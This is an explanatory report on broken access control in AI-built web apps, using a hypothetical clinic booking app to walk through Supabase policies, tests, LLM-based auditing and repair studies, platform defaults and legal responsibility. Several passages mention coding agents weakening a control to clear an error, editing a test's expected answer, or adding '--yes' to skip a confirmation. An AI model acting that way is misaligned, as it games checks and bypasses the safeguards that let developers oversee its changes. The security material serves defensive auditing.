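Supabase's own example shows that a repair can clear this warning and still be wrong. In the example, employees should see the records of colleagues in their department and below their grade. The suggested fix clears the warning by merging two policies into one, but it joins their conditions with `or`. As a result, employees can see the records of everyone in their department, plus those of everyone in the company at or above their grade.

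A person can catch such errors by reading all of a table's policies together. In an October 2026 post on the community blog of the database company Percona, Naryzhnykh does this with a single query on the demo task tracker, whose handwritten policies copy what Lovable and Bolt generate. Anyone can read several of the tracker's tables, but a check for missing row-level security would find nothing wrong because every table has it turned on.

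PostgreSQL keeps its policies in a built-in view, which the clinic's developer could read like this:

```
select tablename, policyname, permissive, roles, cmd, qual, with_check
from pg_policies
where schemaname = 'public'
order by tablename, cmd;
```

The `qual` column holds the condition after `using`. The leftover policy would appear with `true` in that column, next to the owner policy. The list doesn't show grants or whether row-level security is on, so the developer has to check those separately.

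### Testing as a visitor and as two patients

A test can check access rules directly by making a request as a particular user and comparing the response with what that user should get. Supabase recommends a test file for every table, covering reads, inserts, updates and deletes by an anonymous visitor, the owner of a row and a second logged-in user. The tests have to switch to real users' roles because PostgreSQL superusers bypass row-level security.

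Here is part of such a test for the clinic, with shortened identifiers. It runs on a development copy of the database, where the first patient already has one booking:

```
set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claim.sub = 'patient-2';
select is_empty(
  $$ delete from appointments
     where patient_id = 'patient-1' returning id $$,
  'a second patient cannot cancel the booking');

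set local request.jwt.claim.sub = 'patient-1';
select results_eq(
  $$ select reason from appointments
     where patient_id = 'patient-1' $$,
  array['checkup'],
  'the booking is still there');
```

The second half is necessary because when a `using` condition blocks a delete, the delete matches no rows and reports no error. The first test would therefore pass even if the booking had never existed. Reading the booking back as the owner shows that it existed and that the delete did not remove it.

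Even an informal version of this test can work. In *How `OR` in a Postgres RLS policy leaked every flagged row* (divenrastdus), a developer describes opening an app with a new account and finding two of another user's notes. They were visible because PostgreSQL had joined several permissive policies with OR.

The table shows which checks would probably catch six of the clinic's faults from earlier sections.

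| Fault at the clinic | Code scanner | Supabase's Advisor | Test as a visitor | Test as a second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always-true read policy for everyone | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy that admits any logged-in user through `is not null` | No | No | No | Yes |
| Server route with a login check but no ownership check | No | No | No | Yes |
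| Delete route that checks ownership only for logged-in users | No | No | Yes | No |
| Patients can change their own role | No | No | No | Only if the test tries it |

The Advisor sees only the database, so it can't find faults in server code.

Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to check for. With four kinds of caller (a visitor, the booking's owner, another patient and a receptionist) and four operations, the appointments table alone needs 16 expected answers. The clinic's manager should supply these answers, which doesn't require reading any code. If the assistant decides them, it may write the same wrong assumption into both the rule and the test.

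### Reading every route with a language model

Unlike a scanner, a language model can infer from names and surrounding code that a booking probably belongs to a patient. *ABSENTIA* describes a system of the same name that applies this ability to a whole app by reading its source code, without running it.

First, an agent identifies the app's framework, its database and how it decides who may see which records. Two more agents work out how this app declares routes, reads requests and queries data, and write search patterns for each. An ordinary program then applies the patterns and builds a map that links every route to the code behind it.

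Next, an agent takes one route at a time. It lists the properties the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces each one, and tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the property forbids. For the clinic's login-only handler, the property might be that only the patient or a receptionist can get a booking. The agent finds only the `requireLogin` check, which a different patient would also pass, so it reports the route. A last step is to look for pairs of minor weaknesses that become serious together, although none of the test cases required this step.

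The researchers tested the system on BAC-Bench, their collection of 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source apps. The median app has 220 routes. They counted a flaw as found if the system reported it in the vulnerable version. A stricter count also required that the system not report it in the fixed version.

| Method | Flaws found (of 30) | Also silent on the fix | Reports per app | Reports a model verifier confirmed |
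|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 213 (Semgrep) | Not given |
| Agent told to audit the whole app | 3 | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Agent given one route at a time | 18 | Not given | 119 | 41% |
| Full ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 | 77 | 51% |

The last three rows all used the same model, MiniMax-2.5, so most of the improvement came from giving it a list of routes. Without a list, the agent used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered itself finished. A manager who asks an assistant to "check the app for security problems" should expect it to stop early too.

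Listing the properties and trying to break them uncovered only one more flaw, but it cut the number of reports by a third. It is unclear whether it also made the reports more accurate. A security researcher on the team, who did not see the verifier's decisions, confirmed 42% of a sample of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those from the simpler version. Someone has to read all the reports, and by this estimate more than half are false alarms.

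Of the 11 flaws the system missed, three were on routes missing from the map. For the other eight, the agent read the faulty route but did not report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but missed one that the weaker model had caught. Results also vary by chance. In five repeated runs on eight smaller apps, the system found two of the eight flaws in only some of the runs. Because the benchmark contains only 30 flaws, the true detection rate for similar apps could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

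The median run cost $44, and the most expensive, on the largest app, cost $316. After a code change, the system can reuse its verdicts for routes that the change doesn't affect, a median of 37% of routes.

### Letting a program judge the model's claims

Some missed flaws have a check that looks right. In a business-intelligence app, Yang and colleagues found a route that deletes access tokens. Its code asks whether the user may delete a token, but describes the token using the user's own identity. At the clinic, the same mistake would look like this:

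```
const booking = { id: req.params.id, patientId: req.user.id };
if (!canCancel(req.user, booking)) return res.status(403).end();
await db.deleteAppointment(req.params.id);
```

The first line builds a description in which the booking always belongs to the caller, rather than loading the booking itself. The check therefore passes for everybody, and a patient can cancel anyone's visit. When the researchers showed a language model the original code and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

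Their system, FLINT, therefore does not use the model to decide whether a route is safe. The model lists the records that a request can select and quotes each line of code that appears to restrict access. A conventional program then verifies each quoted check. It determines whether the compared values come from the caller, the request or the stored record, whether a failed check stops the request, and whether the check runs before the data access on every path through the code. In the clinic's example, none of the compared values comes from the stored booking, so the program rejects the check.

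If an access remains unprotected, the program returns the reason to the model, which can then point to another check or describe an attack. The program verifies any new check in the same way. The model can't clear a route by making a false claim about the code. The researchers have proved this, but the proof rests on several assumptions and covers only the accesses that the model listed.

FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source apps. The researchers reproduced each flaw on their own copy of the app, using two accounts with minimal rights, and reported them all to the developers. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong record, and in 40 it had no check. Because these were established projects, the results are weak evidence about AI-built apps, but they show that faulty access rules can survive in code that many people have read.

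Ordinary coding agents did better than FLINT on known flaws. The test used 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed routes. All four methods in this table ran on the same DeepSeek model, so "Claude Code" and "Codex" here mean only the agent harnesses.

| Method | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the fixed version | Told the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the route's code once | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
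| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

FLINT often flagged repaired routes because it couldn't verify the new check. It cost about a quarter as much per route as Claude Code. The researchers developed FLINT while running it on these test sets, so it may do worse on new code.

Agents caught over 90% of the flaws in Yang and colleagues' study, while the unguided agent in the ABSENTIA study caught three of 30. The models and flaws differed between the studies, but so did the task. Yang and colleagues told the agents which route to examine and let them open any other file they needed. Together, the two studies suggest that agents are fairly good at judging a particular route but bad at deciding where to look.

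Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most routes are sound. Suppose an app has 100 routes, five of them faulty, and an agent flags 92% of faulty routes and 12% of sound ones. It would flag about 16 routes, only four or five of them faulty. The actual ratio could be better, since recently repaired routes may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. FLINT had the same difficulty on five whole apps. It raised a definite finding on 49% of the routes. The model itself had described an attack in 24 reports, and the researchers judged eight of those to be real or plausible.

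### How often models repair the flaw

Once somebody has found a fault, a model can try to fix it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 46 published flaws in six open-source apps, including the medical-records system OpenEMR. Its benchmark, BAC-Bench, is unrelated to ABSENTIA's benchmark of the same name.

The model received a description of the flaw and the steps to exploit it. The researchers then installed its patch on a working copy of the app and ran two programs, one that attempted the attack and one that tested whether authorized users could still use the feature. A repair counted as a success only if the attack failed and the feature worked.

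| Setup | Patch could be installed | Attack blocked | Feature still works | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, one reply each | 62.5% | 42.8% | 49.5% | 37.7% |
| Same models, shown installation errors | 96.1% | 56.9% | 77.5% | 51.2% |
| Same models, also free to open any file | 93.4% | 72.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude Code and Codex | Not given | Not given | Not given | 77.9% |

Many of the first failures occurred because the models wrote patches with wrong line counts or malformed headers, which the installation tool rejected for reasons unrelated to access control. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 30.4% of the flaws in a single reply and 79.0% when working inside Claude Code. An assistant that can browse the project and see its own errors is the better choice for repairs.

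The third row also shows how the remaining repairs failed. About 6% of attempts blocked the attack but broke the feature, and about 12% kept the feature working but didn't stop the attack. The second kind of failure is worse for the clinic because nobody using the app would notice it.

In one failed repair, a model had to stop an app from reactivating disabled accounts. Its patch checked a nonexistent property called "disabled". The app records that state in a property called "active", defined in a file the model had not seen. Other patches treated a symptom of the flaw or enforced the rule in the wrong place. A check works only if the vulnerable request reaches it before the operation runs. If the clinic's assistant adds a correct ownership check to the new cancellation route but an older route doesn't call it, patients can still cancel other people's visits through the older route.

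The models may repair new flaws somewhat less often than these success rates suggest. The researchers cut off network access so that the models couldn't look up the official fixes, but many of the flaws are several years old, and the models may have seen the fixes in training. However, some generated patches were better than the official ones. One patch for Apache InLong, a data-integration system, also fixed a second flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

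### Asking the assistant to fix its own rules

The models in the repair benchmark were told which flaw to fix. A clinic manager who types "fix any security problems" leaves the assistant to find the flaw first. In Deng and colleagues' replay experiment, a general request for the assistant to review its own changes made little difference. If an assistant found 63% of the flaws, as ABSENTIA did, and repaired 78% of those, it would fix about half of them all. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different flaws and models.

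A failing test leaves the assistant with much less to guess. If the manager or a developer can show that the second patient can cancel the first patient's booking, the assistant has a description of the fault and the steps that produce it, which is roughly what the benchmark's models had. The developer should see the test fail before the repair and pass afterward, and should run it outside the assistant's control, because an assistant that can edit the test might change the expected answer instead of the rule.

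The receptionists' tests also have to run again, because a repair can lock receptionists out. Tests for every other route and table that gives access to bookings have to run again too, since a single test can't reveal an older route that still skips the check. The assistant can list those routes and then examine them one at a time, an approach that raised detection from three flaws to 18 in the ABSENTIA study.

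Reviewing the code with a second model may help a little. MiniMax-2.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together found 23 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, one more than the better model found alone. But a second run of the same model can also find another flaw, so the gain doesn't prove that a different assistant is a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code.

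## Safer platform defaults and the dispute over responsibility

Scans and tests find an open table only after somebody has created it. A database host can prevent some open tables by restricting what new tables allow by default, as Supabase began doing in 2026.

### New tables need a grant

Supabase used to let the "anon" and "authenticated" roles read and change every new table in the "public" schema, so row-level security was the only protection. Under the new default, these roles get no such permissions. The app's web requests fail until somebody grants them access, and Supabase tells developers to treat three steps as a unit. For the clinic's patients, they would be:

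```
grant select on appointments to authenticated;
alter table appointments enable row level security;
create policy "Patients read their own bookings"
on appointments for select to authenticated
using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

Only the grant is new. The table shows how many of the 1,000 bookings a stranger and a patient could each read before and after the change, depending on the SQL an agent writes.

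| What the agent's SQL does | Stranger, old default | Stranger, new default | Patient, old default | Patient, new default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the table and nothing else | 1,000 | Error | 1,000 | Error |
| Creates it with row-level security and the owner policy | 0 | Error | 20 | Error |
| Does the same and grants reading to "authenticated" | 0 | Error | 20 | 20 |
| Creates it and grants reading to both roles, without row-level security | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

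If an agent creates a table and forgets everything else, the table no longer exposes any data. But correct SQL written for the old default now fails for patients too, until somebody adds the grant. In the trade report *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), Firerun expects old scripts and templates to break for this reason, but considers a visible error better than exposing data unnoticed.

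Supabase made the change because agents, scripts and AI platforms now create many tables that no person reviews. Agents create about 60% of the new databases on its platform, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026), a report of an interview with two Supabase executives. Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, said the company wants agents to finish their work without human help, so it must find ways to secure databases that nobody is looking at.

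The 60% doesn't mean that agents created 60% of the exposed databases. Giménez also said that agents start short-lived projects and may abandon them, so agents' share of the databases that hold real people's data could be much lower.

Requiring a grant suits unreviewed work because PostgreSQL enforces the requirement no matter how a table was created. By contrast, the dashboard's automatic row-level security never covered tables created with SQL.

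### Whether the October step took place

Supabase planned the change in three stages. From April 28, 2026, developers could choose the new behavior when they created a project. On May 30 it began rolling out as the default for new projects over a few weeks. On October 30 it was to cover new tables in all existing projects.

There is good evidence for the May stage. On June 10, Supabase's developers applied the same setting to the copies of its software that run on a programmer's own computer. They wrote that the change matches "the new cloud default", in a description reproduced by Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks software tests.

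The October stage is harder to confirm. Firerun reported ten days beforehand that it was still planned. The scanning company Abbi Labs, one of the few to mention the stage afterward, tells customers that new tables have been closed by default since October 30. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Supabase's announcements, lists neither a postponement nor a completion between October 9 and November 13. On November 11, Supabase's security guide still described the automatic grants as current for existing projects.

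The step probably went ahead, and the guide may be out of date. But Supabase has changed its dates before. In January it announced that new projects would lose automatic access to GraphQL, a second way to query the database over the web, within about three weeks. Its April notice gave the date as May 18.

A developer can check the clinic's own project by creating an empty table in Supabase's SQL editor and looking up whether strangers may read it:

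```
create table grant_test (id int);
select has_table_privilege('anon', 'grant_test', 'select');
```

If the answer is false, the new default applies to tables created this way, and the developer can delete the test table.

### What the new default leaves open

Existing tables keep their old grants. If the clinic created its appointments table in 2025 and never turned on row-level security, a stranger can still read all 1,000 rows. The change alone therefore doesn't protect the readable databases that UpGuard reported in September.

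Revoking the old grants would have protected those tables but broken every app that relied on the grants, and Supabase can't tell from a grant whether a table holds blog posts or patients' bookings. It chose to flag tables for review in its Security Advisor and email the owners of active projects. Its GraphQL change shows the risk of altering live projects. The company meant to switch off the interface only in older projects that made no GraphQL requests. In its January notice, also headed *Breaking Change* (2026), Supabase apologized for mistakenly switching off the interface in some projects that had used it recently.

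Functions are another gap. According to Supabase's security guide, turning off automatic access to new tables leaves new functions callable by every role, because PostgreSQL gives that permission through a separate default. The function from the earlier example that returned the whole appointments table with its owner's rights would still do so for a stranger. To prevent this, the clinic's developer also has to remove the general permission to run functions:

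```
alter default privileges for role postgres
  revoke execute on functions from public;
```

As with the change to tables, this affects only functions created afterward. The developer has to grant access to any new function that a policy uses, or the policy will fail.

The new error message could also lead an agent to reopen a table. Suppose the clinic's calendar page requests bookings before the patient has logged in. The request fails, and the message includes a suggested command:

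```
GRANT SELECT ON public.appointments TO anon;
```

Supabase presents this hint as a way for agents to correct themselves. If an agent runs the command while row-level security is off, the error goes away and anyone can read the table. If the failed request came from a logged-in patient, the suggested grant would go to "authenticated", and every patient could read every other patient's bookings.

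This risk is an inference from how the settings work, and nobody appears to have measured how often agents make this mistake. It resembles the fixes Deng and colleagues found in their audit, where an agent made an error disappear by weakening a control. Even then, the clinic would be better off than under the old default, because the suggested command permits only reading. A stranger could see the bookings but not cancel them.

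Supabase also has a setting that turns on row-level security for new tables automatically. With that setting on, following the hint would expose nothing, because a table without policies returns no rows. The agent might then add an always-true policy to fill the empty calendar. This would leave the table just as open to readers, but the policy would be a line of SQL that the Security Advisor can flag.

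Developers who copy Supabase's sample code should also check its grants. The sample in the company's April notice, *Breaking Change* (2026), gives logged-out visitors (the "anon" role) permission to read the table, although its only policy is for logged-in users. Row-level security keeps those visitors from seeing any rows, but if somebody later turns it off to investigate a problem, the visitors can read every row. The clinic has no reason to let logged-out visitors query appointments and should omit that grant. Without it, they would get an error even with row-level security off.

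The same notice includes commands for developers whose apps break. One set restores the automatic grants for future tables, and another gives the public roles full access to all existing tables in the "public" schema. If the clinic's developer ran both to fix one empty page, the public roles would have full access to every table there without row-level security, including any that the new default had kept private. Supabase tells developers to revoke access to private tables afterward, but granting access only to the table that needs it avoids the problem.

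### Limits on what an agent can change

Supabase's agent skill includes the new grant step, and the company updates the skill as the platform changes. Otherwise, a model may write the SQL it learned from older examples. Supabase makes the same point about the skills for its Flutter app toolkit, which teach agents the new version instead of the code they were trained on.

The company says that its skills handle grants correctly by default, but its notice includes no test results. A general security skill reduced flaws in Deng and colleagues' replay experiment, so such instructions can help. But a skill written by a database company can't include the clinic's decision about what receptionists may read, so somebody at the clinic still has to supply it.

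Two other changes in late 2026 limit the damage from a mistaken command. Supabase's command-line tool, which agents often use, previously ran some database commands on the live project by default. It made many changes without asking for confirmation, or asked with "Yes" as the default answer. According to release notes collected by Releasebot, version 3, released on November 2, runs database commands on a local copy by default. It also asks for confirmation before any change to a hosted project, with "No" as the default answer. If nobody can answer, as in an automated script, the command fails unless it includes `--yes`.

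An agent can presumably add `--yes` itself, so the confirmation is a barrier only if the agent harness requires a person to approve that option.

The other change concerns access tokens, which let an agent act on a developer's behalf. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) explains that anyone connecting an agent through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, previously had to give it a full-access token. Since October 6, a developer can restrict the token to chosen projects and to reading the database. With a read-only token, an agent could review the clinic's policies but couldn't drop one or add a grant. An agent that builds new features needs broader rights, so the clinic's developer might use separate tokens for reviewing and building.

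Earlier in the year, Supabase also stopped outsiders from using the public client key to list a database's tables. Its *Breaking Change* (2026) notice scheduled this for March 11 on new projects and April 8 on existing ones. The company called this the first in a series of tighter defaults. The change makes private tables harder to discover but doesn't protect a table whose name is easy to guess. UpGuard found thousands of readable databases by trying the name "users".

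These changes continue earlier work. *Security Retro: 2025* (Supabase, 2026) describes row-level security as powerful but complex for developers new to it, and says that most of Supabase's security changes in 2025 aimed at safer defaults and better tools. One change let new projects turn off the web interface to the database entirely. That would suit the clinic if all its requests went through its own server, because a forgotten policy would no longer expose a table to browsers.

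### What Lovable checks before an app goes live

A database host can block access to a new table, but an app builder also has the user's request and the generated code, and knows when the app is published. Lovable runs a "Quick scan" whenever a customer publishes an app, which according to Cornelißen checks for missing access rules, among other problems. A more thorough "Deep scan" runs only when the customer starts it from the security page. Lovable acknowledges that neither scan guarantees complete security.

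The clinic's manager may not know that the second scan exists or why the first isn't enough. The customer also decides what to do with the results, as Lovable said when Khan reported the exposed exam app. A warning about a policy on the appointments table helps only if the manager understands that it means strangers can read the records of patients' visits.

In November 2026, Lovable's security chief proposed suspending apps whose owners don't fix serious leaks. This would help when an owner ignores warnings or has forgotten about the app, but it would require a detector accurate enough to justify taking a business offline. Many apps send records to every visitor on purpose, so Lovable couldn't suspend every app with a publicly readable table.

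Suspension might not stop the leak, either. If Lovable took down the clinic's booking page but the appointments were in the clinic's own Supabase project, the database would still respond to requests sent directly to it. Someone would have to correct the policy or revoke the grant to protect the patients, which may require the clinic's cooperation. Lovable would probably have more control over apps that use its own database feature.

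Lovable also wants customers to better understand how the software they build works. In September 2026, it bought Sutro, whose founder and three engineers will work on this. A plain statement such as "any logged-in patient can read all 1,000 bookings" would let the manager recognize a mistake without reading SQL. The statement would have to come from the actual database settings, because a model that misread the policy could give false reassurance.

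### Who should have prevented the leak

Lovable disputes CVE-2025-48757, the official entry for the open tables that Palmer and Low reported in 2025. The entry, which Tenable reproduces, includes Lovable's objection that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Lovable's documentation also makes customers responsible for ensuring that an app meets the security requirements of its intended use.

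There are good reasons to give customers some of the responsibility. Only the clinic can decide whether a receptionist may read the reason for a visit. The clinic can also change its database after Lovable has generated the app, for example by turning off row-level security to make a page load, and Lovable can't prevent every such mistake.

But many of Lovable's customers can't read the code they are supposed to check for safety. Amjad Masad, chief executive of its competitor Replit, made this argument in a statement that Semafor published in 2025: "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs." He said a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose sensitive data by accident.

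A year later, Masad answered Red Access's report on exposed apps by saying that Replit's users choose whether their apps are public. Both statements can be right. A clinic manager can understand a button marked "Public" if the app builder explains it and hasn't preselected it, but may be unable to tell whether a policy's condition is correct. Responsibility can reasonably depend on which kind of decision the customer had to make.

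The clinic's 50 patients further complicate Lovable's argument. The clinic's manager may have accepted Lovable's terms, but the patients made no agreement with Lovable and cannot inspect the database. The terms may help settle a dispute between the clinic and its supplier, but they don't make the patients' data safer.

Scale is another reason to expect more of the builder. Lovable generates SQL for many thousands of projects. If its tool often omits the line that enables row-level security, the company can fix the tool or add a check once, instead of leaving thousands of customers to each find the omission. A builder can also learn which mistakes recur by comparing many apps, which the manager can't do with only one.

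Lovable replied to Crissy Field that the exposure is an industry-wide problem. This is consistent with UpGuard's results, and the faults Crissy Field found were in customers' apps, not in Lovable's own systems. But a fault can be common across an industry because several companies rely on the same unsafe default. That makes Supabase's change more important, though builders are still responsible for checking the SQL they generate.

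Some failures are clearly the platform's responsibility. In 2026 a missing ownership check in Lovable's service exposed customers' projects. According to The Next Web, the flaw stayed open for 48 days after the company closed a researcher's report without escalating it. Lovable's recent incidents together exposed source code, database credentials, chat histories and personal data. A fault like this could have exposed the clinic even if its manager had written every access rule correctly.

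The clinic's possible faults suggest a practical division of responsibility, based on who had the information and control needed to prevent each one.

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| A new table was open before anyone had written a rule | The database host, through its default |
| The builder's SQL left out row-level security | The app builder, by checking what it generates |
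| Nobody decided whether receptionists may read the reason for a visit | The clinic |
| The manager stated the right rule, but the generated policy broke it | The app builder |
| The manager understood a clear warning and published anyway | The clinic |
| The builder's own service leaked the project's credentials | The app builder |

Several parties can share responsibility for a failure. If Supabase opens a table by default, Lovable omits the policy and the manager ignores a vague warning, each of them has missed a chance to protect the bookings. The manager has the least information, since the app shows neither the default nor the policy.

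### Data-protection law

As of early December 2026, no data-protection authority or court appears to have publicly decided who is responsible when an AI-built app exposes data in this way. The argument so far rests on contracts, product design and the disputed CVE.

Organizations in the EU may nevertheless have to act quickly after a leak. Cornelißen notes that an exposure of personal data can be a breach that must be reported under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) within 72 hours of the organization learning of it. The controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the authority. For the booking app, the controller would normally be the clinic, even if the manager has never seen the code.

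The countdown to the deadline begins when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, so an email from a security researcher could start it. A manager who dismissed the email as spam might overlook the leak and miss the deadline. The clinic therefore needs someone who reads such reports and can quickly cut off access to an exposed database table, as well as records that show who may have accessed it.

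Supabase would normally be a processor, a company that handles personal data on the clinic's behalf, and the GDPR gives processors their own duty to keep data secure. If Lovable hosts the database, it probably processes the patients' data too. If it only generated the code and the bookings never pass through its systems, its role is less clear, and the clinic might have to rely on its contract with Lovable to recover any losses.
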